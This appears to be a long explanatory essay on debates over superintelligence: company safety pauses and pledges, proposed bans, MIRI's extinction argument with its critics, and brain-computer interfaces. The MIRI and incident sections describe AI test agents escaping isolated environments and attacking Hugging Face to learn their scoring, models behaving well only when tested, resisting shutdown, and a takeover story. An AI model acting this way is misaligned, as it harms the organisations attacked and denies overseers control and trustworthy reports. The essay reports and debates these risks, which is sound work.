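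Some benefits would also arrive more slowly. Amodei's "virtual biologist" runs experiments and decides what to do next, while a Scientist AI would propose theories and leave the rest to people. The Scientist AI paper is a research plan, so nobody yet knows how much ability an AI would lose without agency. If the loss were small, Bengio's approach would look much better than a cap, because it would keep most of the science.

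### Whether companies keep their own limits

Most of these limits are voluntary so far, and the record of voluntary limits is mixed. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control superintelligence. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. That month Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share. OpenAI had published no yearly schedule, so outsiders would have struggled to tell whether it was behind.

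Anthropic's main pledge lasted longer. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. A version that took effect on 24 February 2026 weakened the pledge. Semafor (February 2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In "Racing to the Precipice", a close rival tempts the leader to cut safety, so the pledge no longer applies when it is most needed.

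Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had argued that early commitments like these should be rough, because waiting for mature standards could take decades. Companies could try them, notice the problems and revise them, much as they do with products. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company. His argument is a good defence of vague first drafts. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their commitments, but a company can revise a rule often and weaken it each time.

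Both companies did stop some work in 2026. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent escaped its closed training environment. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

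Anthropic's postponement of its next model went further because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. The company paused the general release of new frontier models and put off full internal use of one. It also moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, The Straits Times reports. This suggests that the time was useful, but also that Anthropic had been developing frontier models on systems with those issues, though many may have been minor.

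In every case, the company chose when to stop and when to resume. The pauses are decent evidence that developers will give up a few weeks, especially after something goes wrong, but little evidence about whether a developer would give up a year while its competitors carried on. thezvi notes that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

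METR's findings in November show what a slowdown has to overcome. After Anthropic invited it to examine internal data and interview staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It believed that much of the increase came from AI's own help. Other things also changed over that year, so reports implying that AI doubled the speed by itself go beyond what METR found. Amodei had called for pacing only two months before, so the findings don't show that pacing failed. But if progress is twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to prepare for any given capability, and a six-week delay restores little of that time.

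The companies have also made promises together. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that the accord relies on self-regulation, and that Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable. Altman notes that the companies agreed to establish safety standards and thinks perplexity could help with that. A shared promise is somewhat better than a private one because competitors will complain if a company breaks it, but no signatory can take another to court for breaking this one.

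### The objection that the limits are too weak

Critics who want stronger limits complain that the proposals leave out the hardest parts. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't. Without a number, every company can support the cap and assume that the cap is above whatever model the company is training.

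OpenAI replies that it has to start somewhere. It published its perplexity scores, which help its competitors, and it asks for shared standards because it doesn't know whether other companies are being as careful. It also accepts that applying those standards will require judgement. Publishing the scores was a real concession, and Microsoft followed with its own. But OpenAI knows its models better than anyone else does, and it could have proposed a first limit for others to debate.

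thezvi thinks that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". He supports Amodei's principles but doubts that the audits would have any teeth, because a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. He also claims that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

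Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, so he wants legislation. He would let states go further than federal law and keep companies liable for harm even when they had followed the rules. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks companies should set voluntary standards in parallel because laws take time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that the US government could already, with little setup time, require American companies to pace development. If so, enforcement is missing mainly for lack of political will.

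### The objection that the limits cost too much

Others think the limits go too far. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the criticism of Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up. He objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also argues that rules only companies with many lawyers can follow would let established developers shut out new ones. Rules for frontier models would not affect most start-ups, including his, but they would make it harder to challenge Anthropic or OpenAI, and both companies must know this. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse him of trying to capture regulators. Independent audits and liability for harm would at least impose costs on Anthropic too.

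A slowdown also delays the benefits. Amodei responds that progress "will still seem fast", and OpenAI that some benefits aren't worth the loss of control. Neither says how many months of delayed cures the limits would justify.

The objection about the lead is harder to answer. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was holding back its next model. Alberto reports that Trump responded to the September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. A law would address competition from Google but not from China.

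Amodei would protect the American lead over China by keeping export controls, improving security against theft, and trying to stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. But he estimates that the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, and he hopes to gain an extra year or two by slowing down. If China kept up its present pace, a slowdown that long would use up the whole lead. His plan therefore depends on Chinese companies slowing down too, either because they have fewer chips and less to copy or because their government agrees to it.

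## The case for not building it

Some opponents of superintelligence want governments to prohibit it until developers have met certain conditions, and others want to prohibit it permanently. A danger that research could remove supports a ban only until someone removes the danger. The case for a permanent ban has to rest on a danger that will never go away, or on an objection that would apply even to a perfectly safe superintelligence.

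### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known conditional proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and set two conditions for lifting it:

1. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably".
2. The public must strongly support building it.

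The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of AI. It launched the statement on 22 October 2025, though its press release is now dated March 2026. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the day of the launch. The statement's website has since recorded 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

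The signatories are unusually varied. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton beside Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. A former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff signed, as did Prince Harry, two evangelical leaders and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. The Future of Life Institute says researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. The list is good evidence that opposition to superintelligence crosses political and religious lines, but weaker evidence that superintelligence is dangerous, since most of the signatories have no special knowledge of AI.

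The institute had made a blunter demand in March 2023, when it asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The 2025 statement falls between the two. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi reads it as allowing ordinary AI and forbidding only work with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence.

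Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI at the White House, objected to the first condition. He would have kept quiet if the statement had opposed ever building superintelligence, but he didn't see how research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". Researchers may need to study very capable systems to learn how to make them safe, so a ban could either block the research needed to lift it or require someone to license exceptions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised by Ball's objection because he had assumed the condition was a compromise to win over people like Ball.

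Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice. One reader of thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Probably none had before people started using it. Societies mostly learned to use fire and cars safely through accidents, and the case for treating superintelligence differently depends on whether anyone would survive the first serious one.

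### A permanent ban in Congress

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban with no condition for lifting it. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw any AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that developers could easily modify to do so. It would also outlaw any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and courts could dissolve companies that did. The bill would separately pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules.

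The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader than Bostrom's. It includes AI that merely matches people, which is AGI under most definitions, and a strict court might decide that it already covers the best models of 2026.

Sanders defends the bill in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) by asking whether people really want something smarter than themselves that "could act independently of human control". That danger is a reason to wait until somebody can control it. Even one of the bill's supporters, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". There is a practical case for leaving out a condition for lifting the ban, because companies would immediately start arguing that they had met it. Congress could also repeal a "permanent" ban whenever it liked.

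The Los Angeles Times considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. After the November elections, Sanders urged "the new Democratic majority" to ban superintelligence, Common Dreams reports. But Trump has resisted much weaker rules and could veto a ban.

### MIRI's argument

MIRI also proposes a conditional ban that would last at least until scientists agree that people can build superintelligence without destroying themselves. It thinks this could take several generations of researchers, so the ban could outlast everyone alive today.

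Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The argument has four steps:

1. Training does not let developers choose an AI's goals precisely.
2. Resources and survival help to achieve almost any goal.
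3. A superintelligence that came into conflict with people would win.
4. People would not get a second attempt.

### Choosing an AI's goals

Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that developers arrange billions of numbers and use an algorithm to adjust them as a model processes trillions of words. They don't write the model's goals into it, and nobody can tell from the finished numbers what it will try to do.

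MIRI divides the alignment problem into outer alignment, which means picking the right goal, and inner alignment, which means getting any particular goal into the system. It considers inner alignment more fundamental and illustrates it with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People ended up wanting sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until they invented junk food. An AI trained to be helpful could likewise acquire a goal that coincides with helpfulness in training and diverges from it later. Tests might not reveal this, since an AI that recognises a test has a reason to behave well during it.

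Kraus replies that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, try clever test cases and make changes. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, adds that developers train the most capable models on human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking. She argues that when those models have harmed people, the motives have hardly been alien. Chatbots flatter users because it keeps them coming back. She also points out that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write an AI's code by hand, so current training methods can't be his main reason for it.

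These replies give some reason to think an AI's goals will be roughly human. That may not be enough, since many tyrants have had human values. Collier agrees that fixes for a small model from 2023 may not work on much more capable systems. The objections weaken the claim that an AI's goals will be strange and indifferent to people more than they weaken the claim that developers can't choose those goals precisely.

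### Resources and survival

Stockfish, a chess program, has no feelings about winning, but it protects its queen because losing the queen usually loses the game. Similarly, MIRI expects a superintelligence to treat shutdown, changes to its goal and shortages of energy or computers as obstacles. It could have reason to harm people without hating them, because they use land and power that it could put to other purposes and might build a second superintelligence to compete with it. Its factories might also give off enough heat and waste to make the planet uninhabitable.

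Bengio tries to avoid this step by proposing an AI without goals. MIRI doubts that such a system could do much, because completing a long, difficult task requires an AI to keep pursuing an objective when its plans go wrong.

Economists have a different reply, based on comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can write 1,000 programs or cook 100 meals in an hour, and a person can write one program or cook one meal. In the time each takes to cook a meal, the AI could write ten programs and the person only one. If the AI trades five programs for a meal, both gain, although the AI is better at both tasks. This shows that trading is better than leaving each other alone, but not that it is better for the AI than taking the person's kitchen. MIRI gives the example of horses, which people stopped "trading" with once they had cars.

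Collier thinks the book answers some objections of this kind well and others less convincingly. One objection she lists is that the AI might not care enough to kill us. This has some force, because humanity needs only a tiny share of the resources a superintelligence could eventually use, so even a slight preference for keeping people alive might save them. But they could still lose all control over their future, which would also be an existential catastrophe.

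### Whether a superintelligence would win

MIRI asks readers to imagine, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people. In a week they would do about 200 years of thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the resulting conflict with humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army.

MIRI accepts that experiments would slow down AIs doing scientific research, just as a car that is a hundred times faster doesn't make a shopping trip a hundred times quicker. It expects them to work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully because they can't run many tests. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a story about an AI called Sable, which secretly copies itself, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic.

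Kraus objects that intelligence isn't the same as power, and that people could strengthen every barrier in Sable's way. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could tighten security, and cheap AI systems could watch the expensive ones. By then, billions of other capable AI agents might also exist, with their own reasons to stop any one system from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to align those agents either, so the agents might cooperate with each other instead. Kraus thinks even imperfect alignment might prevent this.

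Kraus's precautions could plausibly stop an AI slightly more capable than people, but they seem less likely to hold for years against one that far surpassed everyone at science and persuasion, especially if its owners kept giving it more access because it was useful. The bottlenecks that Amodei describes in medicine also apply to weapons, which have to be tested and manufactured. But anyone who expects AI to fit a century of medical progress into a decade should expect it to speed up weapons research too.

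### A single attempt

Engineers usually learn from failures, and MIRI thinks the first serious failure of a superintelligence could kill everyone. Successful tests on weaker systems would not show that a superintelligence is safe, because an AI that can't take over is in a different position from one that can. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth.

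Collier argues that this depends on a fast takeoff, a rapid jump from below human ability to far above it. The book gives fast takeoff only two sentences. If progress is more gradual, less capable systems will misbehave first, and people will have several chances to catch them and learn. Yudkowsky denies that his argument needs a fast takeoff. Kraus also sees no reason to expect a sharp divide between AI that is weak enough to study and AI that is too strong to stop.

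Gradual progress would help, but at some point there would still be a first system able to win, and it would have had good reason to behave until then. The question is whether methods that work on one model also work on a slightly better one. Kraus suggests using each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust. They add in the book's online material that people can't tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right. As a general rule this would be too strong, since people often recognise solutions they couldn't have found. But nobody has a way to check an alignment proposal as a computer can check a mathematical proof, line by line.

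### What the argument supports

The critics mostly attack the book's certainty. If each of the four steps were 70% likely given the earlier ones, the chance of all four would be about 24%. That is far below what Yudkowsky and Soares claim but still a very good reason for caution. Replying to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier wrote that she would agree with a book arguing that there was "an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die". Showing that extinction is not certain therefore does little to weaken the case for a conditional ban.

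The philosopher Will MacAskill accepts that the risk is serious but doesn't want a ban to be the main goal. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he recommends "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each help a little, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. He doesn't see how anyone can be so confident that all this work would fall short. He had also argued that a badly designed halt would let slower companies catch up, so more companies would be racing if work resumed before anyone had solved alignment.

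MacAskill also worries that calls for a ban put people off. He once tried to interest someone who could have doubled charitable funding for AI safety, but that person assumed "AI safety" meant stopping AI and thought it a dumb idea. Another commenter asked how his small measures could add up to a delay of several decades. They probably can't provide enough delay if MIRI is right about how long alignment will take. But they might if alignment needs only a few years, and the case for a worldwide ban would then be weaker.

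### The incidents of 2026

When Kraus compared superintelligence with nuclear weapons in December 2025, he could still say that its predecessors were mostly harmless chat assistants. That claim became harder to make in 2026. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which models under test got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face and four other services. Meta's model had internet access because someone had misconfigured the test.

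These cases are good evidence that current training doesn't reliably keep an agent within its authorised task, and that developers can't always contain one that goes beyond it. They also give some support to the claim that AI systems will seek whatever helps them reach a goal. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them. About 700 of 1,200 agents joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. This weakens the hope that large numbers of AI agents will keep each other in check.

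But trying to score well is close to what developers train models to do, so the attack is poor evidence that AI will develop goals unrelated to its training. None of these models was a superintelligence, and people discovered what the agents had done and stopped them. The incidents therefore can't show that a superintelligence would want to disempower humanity or that it would succeed. A handful of disclosed cases also can't show how often this happens, because outsiders don't know how many tests ended without trouble.

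The incidents partly test Kraus's complaint about the Sable story, in which investigators always blame human hackers and nobody suspects an AI. In reality, investigators did trace the attack to AI agents, but slowly. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ended on 13 July, but the company didn't work out that its own agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

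Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". An optimist could reply that MIRI's picture of a single attempt leaves out warning shots, and that past ones led companies to pause some of their work. But MIRI already expected the first systems that scheme or deceive to be bad at it, and feared that people would therefore conclude that such behaviour is harmless. Both interpretations are reasonable and fit the evidence so far.

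### Objections to a safe superintelligence

If alignment were solved, MIRI's argument would no longer apply, but the Statement's second condition still would, because people could refuse a superintelligence that scientists had declared safe. They might refuse because they feared losing their purpose, independence or dignity.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, objects to building machines that replace people. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues against AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with only one or two of these, such as a narrow program for designing drugs, can remain a tool, but a system with all three can take over a person's whole role. Once patients could go to a machine that never made mistakes, they would no longer need a human surgeon, even if she wanted to keep operating.

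Bostrom takes this worry seriously in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a world where technology can do everything better than people. He thinks the problem goes well beyond jobs. If a pill kept everyone fit and a machine could put knowledge straight into the brain, people would have less reason to exercise or study. He replies that pleasure, rich experience and activities that are worthwhile in themselves would all remain. People could also take on artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole using only clubs. And some purposes would survive because it matters who fulfils them, such as honouring one's dead parents, which a machine can't do on someone's behalf.

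This answers the fear of boredom well, but it answers the fear of being useless less fully. Little happens if a golfer walks off the course, but a surgeon's patients depend on her. Still, it would be perverse to leave people ill so that doctors can feel needed, and nobody regrets the smallpox vaccine for that reason. The fear of being useless is therefore a weak objection to any particular cure, but a stronger one to a future in which nobody needs anyone else's help.

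Dependence is a more practical worry. People who rely on a superintelligence for medicine, law and engineering will gradually stop training others to do those jobs, and after a generation they may be unable to manage without it or notice if it starts making mistakes. Perfect alignment would make mistakes rarer but wouldn't restore the lost skills. One person can't avoid this by refusing to use AI, because hospitals and courts would still depend on it. Societies could keep some people trained, as navies still teach officers to navigate by the stars, but such training is hard to fund when the skills seem pointless.

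The objection from dignity is the hardest to define. Hardin reports that Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland who signed the Statement, thinks pursuing superintelligence threatens "the very foundations of our common humanity". *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican doctrinal note on AI, gives a fuller account. It argues that human intelligence is more than the ability to perform tasks, because it also involves the body, relationships with others and the search for truth. It warns against treating AI as a substitute for God and becoming enslaved to something people have made. But it does not call for a ban on superintelligence, and it teaches that a person's worth doesn't depend on their abilities. If that is right, a machine can't take away anyone's dignity just by being cleverer. People could still use a superintelligence to treat each other as if only ability mattered, though they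 could also do that without one.

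## The case for merging people with machines

People who fear that superintelligence will leave them behind could try to keep up by joining their minds to AI instead of opposing it. This could mean getting brain implants, gradually replacing parts of the brain with electronics, or copying the mind into a computer, known as uploading. The idea comes from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. Musk and Altman have each helped found a company that might make merging possible.

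### Transhumanism before the AI companies

The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the term "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay of the same name. He thought humanity could transcend itself as a species through science and better living conditions, with "man remaining man". He did not propose merging people with computers. His support for eugenics is one reason critics distrust the movement's origins.

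In 1990 the philosopher Max More went further than Huxley, whose transhumans would still have been human. In "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy", More described a family of philosophies that aim at a posthuman condition, which he hoped to reach himself. He and his fellow Extropians, a largely Californian group, wanted to live indefinitely, raise their intelligence and redesign themselves as they saw fit.

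Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, brought these ideas into academic philosophy. In "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" (2008), he defined a posthuman as someone with at least one capacity, such as healthy lifespan, thinking or emotion, far beyond what any present person could reach without new technology. His case starts from the fact that most people would like another healthy year and a better memory. He sees no obvious point at which more of either would stop being good for them.

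Some transhumanists look to superintelligence because they are short of time. A fifty-year-old who wants to live for centuries can't wait for medicine to progress at its usual pace, and genetic enhancement would mostly benefit people who haven't been born yet. Bostrom's 2003 list of what a superintelligence would probably develop includes uploading and an end to ageing. A fifty-year-old may therefore see superintelligence as the only technology that could arrive soon enough.

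The same hopes can be a reason to oppose the race, since extinction would end any chance of a longer life. Transhumanists who now oppose it include Yudkowsky and Zoltan Istvan, who ran for US president in 2016 on a transhumanist platform. Yudkowsky still wants people to become much cleverer, and he has suggested making some of them clever enough to solve alignment before anyone builds superintelligence.

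### Kurzweil, Musk and Altman

Kurzweil's forecast is the best known. Buntz (2025), in *Altman's rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams*, reports that Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines by 2045 and human intelligence to "expand a millionfold". In his books, Kurzweil imagines tiny robots travelling through the blood and connecting the outer layer of the brain to computers in the cloud. He relies heavily on the long fall in the price of computing, which is good evidence about computers but little evidence about whether anyone can get such robots safely into a living brain.

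Musk is more worried than Kurzweil. He fears that superintelligence would leave people in the position of pet Labradors, and he offers merging with machines as a form of protection. In 2016 he founded Neuralink to develop brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or both. He has said that the company's long-term purpose is to let people be "symbiotic with AI", and in 2019 he said that people would have "the option of merging with AI".

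In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, Altman argued that two species will clash if both want to dominate the planet and only one can. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", because everyone would then be on one team. Otherwise, he wrote, people might serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the simple program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do. He thought that superhuman AI probably could not be stopped and that the world should start coordinating.

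Altman also thought the merge had begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. These are strange examples to recommend a merge, since he admitted that he had become badly addicted to the internet, and a feed that holds someone's attention against his wishes does not serve his interests. He also counted becoming close friends with a chatbot as a possible merge, but friends can still want different things. A merge would prevent the conflict he feared only if it made people and AI want the same things, and connecting them does not do that by itself. He was still using the idea in June 2025, when he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*.

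There is also a political argument for merging. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* suggests that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine". The alternative, it argues, is to limit technology, which it expects to require unprecedented surveillance and coercion. Merging is therefore attractive to people who want neither a ban nor to be left behind, but only if it works.

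### Merge Labs

On 15 January 2026 Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, announced that it had raised $252m. Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026) lists OpenAI, Bain Capital and the video-game developer Gabe Newell among the investors. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) calls brain-computer interfaces a natural way for anyone to interact with AI and says OpenAI will help Merge build scientific AI models. It describes Altman's involvement in Merge as "in a personal capacity", though he also runs OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* notes that the size of OpenAI's investment is unknown.

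Neuralink's electrodes have to sit close to the neurons they record. Merge wants to reach many more neurons without implanting a device in brain tissue, and its founders explained their method in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Ultrasound can travel many centimetres into the brain and show details about a tenth of a millimetre across. A cube of that size contains dozens of neurons, so it is hard to measure each one's activity with ultrasound alone. Merge therefore hopes to get special proteins into neurons, which would change the ultrasound signal when the neurons are active. Software would then interpret the pattern. Ultrasound can also alter brain activity, so a later device might also send information into the brain.

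Most of this does not exist yet in a usable form. Merge hasn't explained how it would deliver the proteins. Gene therapy is the likely method, but no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Early devices might have to sit under the skull, on the brain's outer membrane, because bone blurs ultrasound. Merge is thinking "in decades rather than years", and Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's brain chips*, which relays a report in *Nature*, also gives a timeline of decades. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, Merge's technology is unlikely to be ready.

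Altman wants something more modest for himself than his essay describes. Buntz reports that he wants to "think something and have ChatGPT respond to it", and that he said he might want the device to be read-only. УНІАН's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* adds that he would not have anything implanted in his own head. A read-only device would save him from typing, but it would not make him any cleverer than someone typing to the same chatbot.

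### The bandwidth argument

Merge's launch text, part of which Live Forever Club's *Merge Labs* reproduces, calls for raising the bandwidth of brain interfaces by several orders of magnitude. Bandwidth here means how much information passes between a brain and a computer each second. Musk's case for Neuralink also depends on it:

1. AI will become far more capable than unaided people.
2. People can't keep up because the link between brain and computer is too slow.
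3. A much faster link would therefore keep people relevant.

Musk blames the body for the slow link between people and machines, complaining that "you just can't communicate through your fingers." But fingers are a bottleneck only if the mind has much more to send than they can transmit.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that it doesn't. They reviewed measurements from almost a century of research and estimate that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For example, an expert typist types 120 words a minute, which is ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Variations in how hard she hits the keys don't count, because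 they don't change the text.

The figure is approximate. Their results include about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits, 39 for speech, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. All of these are far below the rate at which the senses take in information, about a billion bits per second.

Their best evidence that the body isn't what slows people down comes from people who solve Rubik's cubes blindfolded. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, then solved it blindfolded in roughly another seven. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. If his hands had been much slower than his mind, he should have needed far less time to study the cube than to solve it.

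Zheng and Meister call the opposite belief "the Musk illusion". A person could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, so she feels as if she could do them all, but she does them one at a time. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

These results are strong but not conclusive evidence that a faster connection would bring much less than Musk hopes. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that people produced all of them through their natural bodies. The brain could contain a faster stream of plans or meanings that no one has measured. Jiang doubts that such a stream would be orders of magnitude faster, because brains evolved to control bodies at the speed bodies move.

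Matt Angle, who runs the implant maker Paradromics, gives a different reply in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He compares an implant to a police speed camera, which needs high resolution to read a number plate even though the plate holds very little information. An implant may likewise have to record a great many neurons to recover a few bits. Angle sells such implants, but he is right about this, and Jiang agrees. His argument supports giving patients better electrodes, but it gives no reason to think that a person with better electrodes would have more to say.

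Sending information into the brain faces similar problems. The eyes already deliver far more than anyone can use, so more input wouldn't speed up thinking. Skills are even harder to transfer, because someone who copied a pianist's brain activity would have different hands, muscles and habits, and Jiang expects that she would still have to practise. The best results so far are narrow. Buntz describes an experimental implant that improved epilepsy patients' recall in particular memory tasks by about 37%. Nobody has shown how to write a fact or an idea into a brain, but Jiang doesn't rule it out.

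### What implants can do now

Neuralink had implanted its devices in 21 people by late January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026). All were in trials for people with paralysis or serious speech problems, and no regulator has approved the device for general use. Neuralink says it has seen no serious harm from the device. In the first patient, some of the threads that carry the electrodes slipped out of place, and engineers had to adjust the software to make up for the lost signals.

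On 28 October, Neuralink published its fastest speech result. One participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, reached 75 words a minute with an error rate of 5.8%, or about one wrong word in seventeen, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026). The result is preliminary and self-reported.

University researchers have slower systems with better evidence. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that a participant who typed by attempting finger movements reached 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6% of words. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man who has used a speech implant on his own for two years and works full time.

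The table converts these speeds into bits per second with Zheng and Meister's method for typing. It ignores errors.

| Method | User | Words per minute | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking to an audience | Healthy speaker | 160 | 13 | Zheng and Meister |
| Typing | Healthy expert | 120 | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Neuralink speech implant | One patient, preliminary result | 75 | 6.3 | El Español |
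| Stanford speech implant, 2023 | One patient | 62 | 5.2 | Zheng and Meister |
| Neuralink typing with imagined fingers | Fastest patients | 40 | 3.3 | Tesla Mag |
| Typing with attempted finger movements | Faster of two patients | 22 | 1.8 | Brown University |

Moving a cursor is the one task in which patients with implants have caught up with able-bodied people. Neuralink says an able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second. Several of its participants have reached that range, and one exceeded it in his first week. Devices that need no surgery can be much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that people managed about 5 to 6 bits per second with a mouse but less than half a bit with Brainfingers, a headband that picks up signals from the forehead.

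Paradromics claims more than 200 bits per second for its implant. That figure comes from a benchmark that measures how much information the device can collect, so it doesn't conflict with the 10 bits per second that people produce.

These results are wonderful for patients. Kenneth Schock, who has ALS, used Neuralink's implant to tell his wife "I love you" in a synthetic copy of his old voice. But implants have restored only part of what healthy people can already do. The fastest speech system is half as fast as normal speech, so a healthy person who had brain surgery to get it would talk more slowly through it than with her own voice.

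The claims about enhancement go far beyond this. On 30 October Musk promised that output "will vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing" within a few years. УНІАН reports that Neuralink plans to start implanting healthy people by 2030. The company calls its product Telepathy, but The Debrief's *Neuralink's First Human Trials Mark One Year of Control Through Telepathy* explains that users control devices and can't read each other's thoughts or send thoughts to each other.

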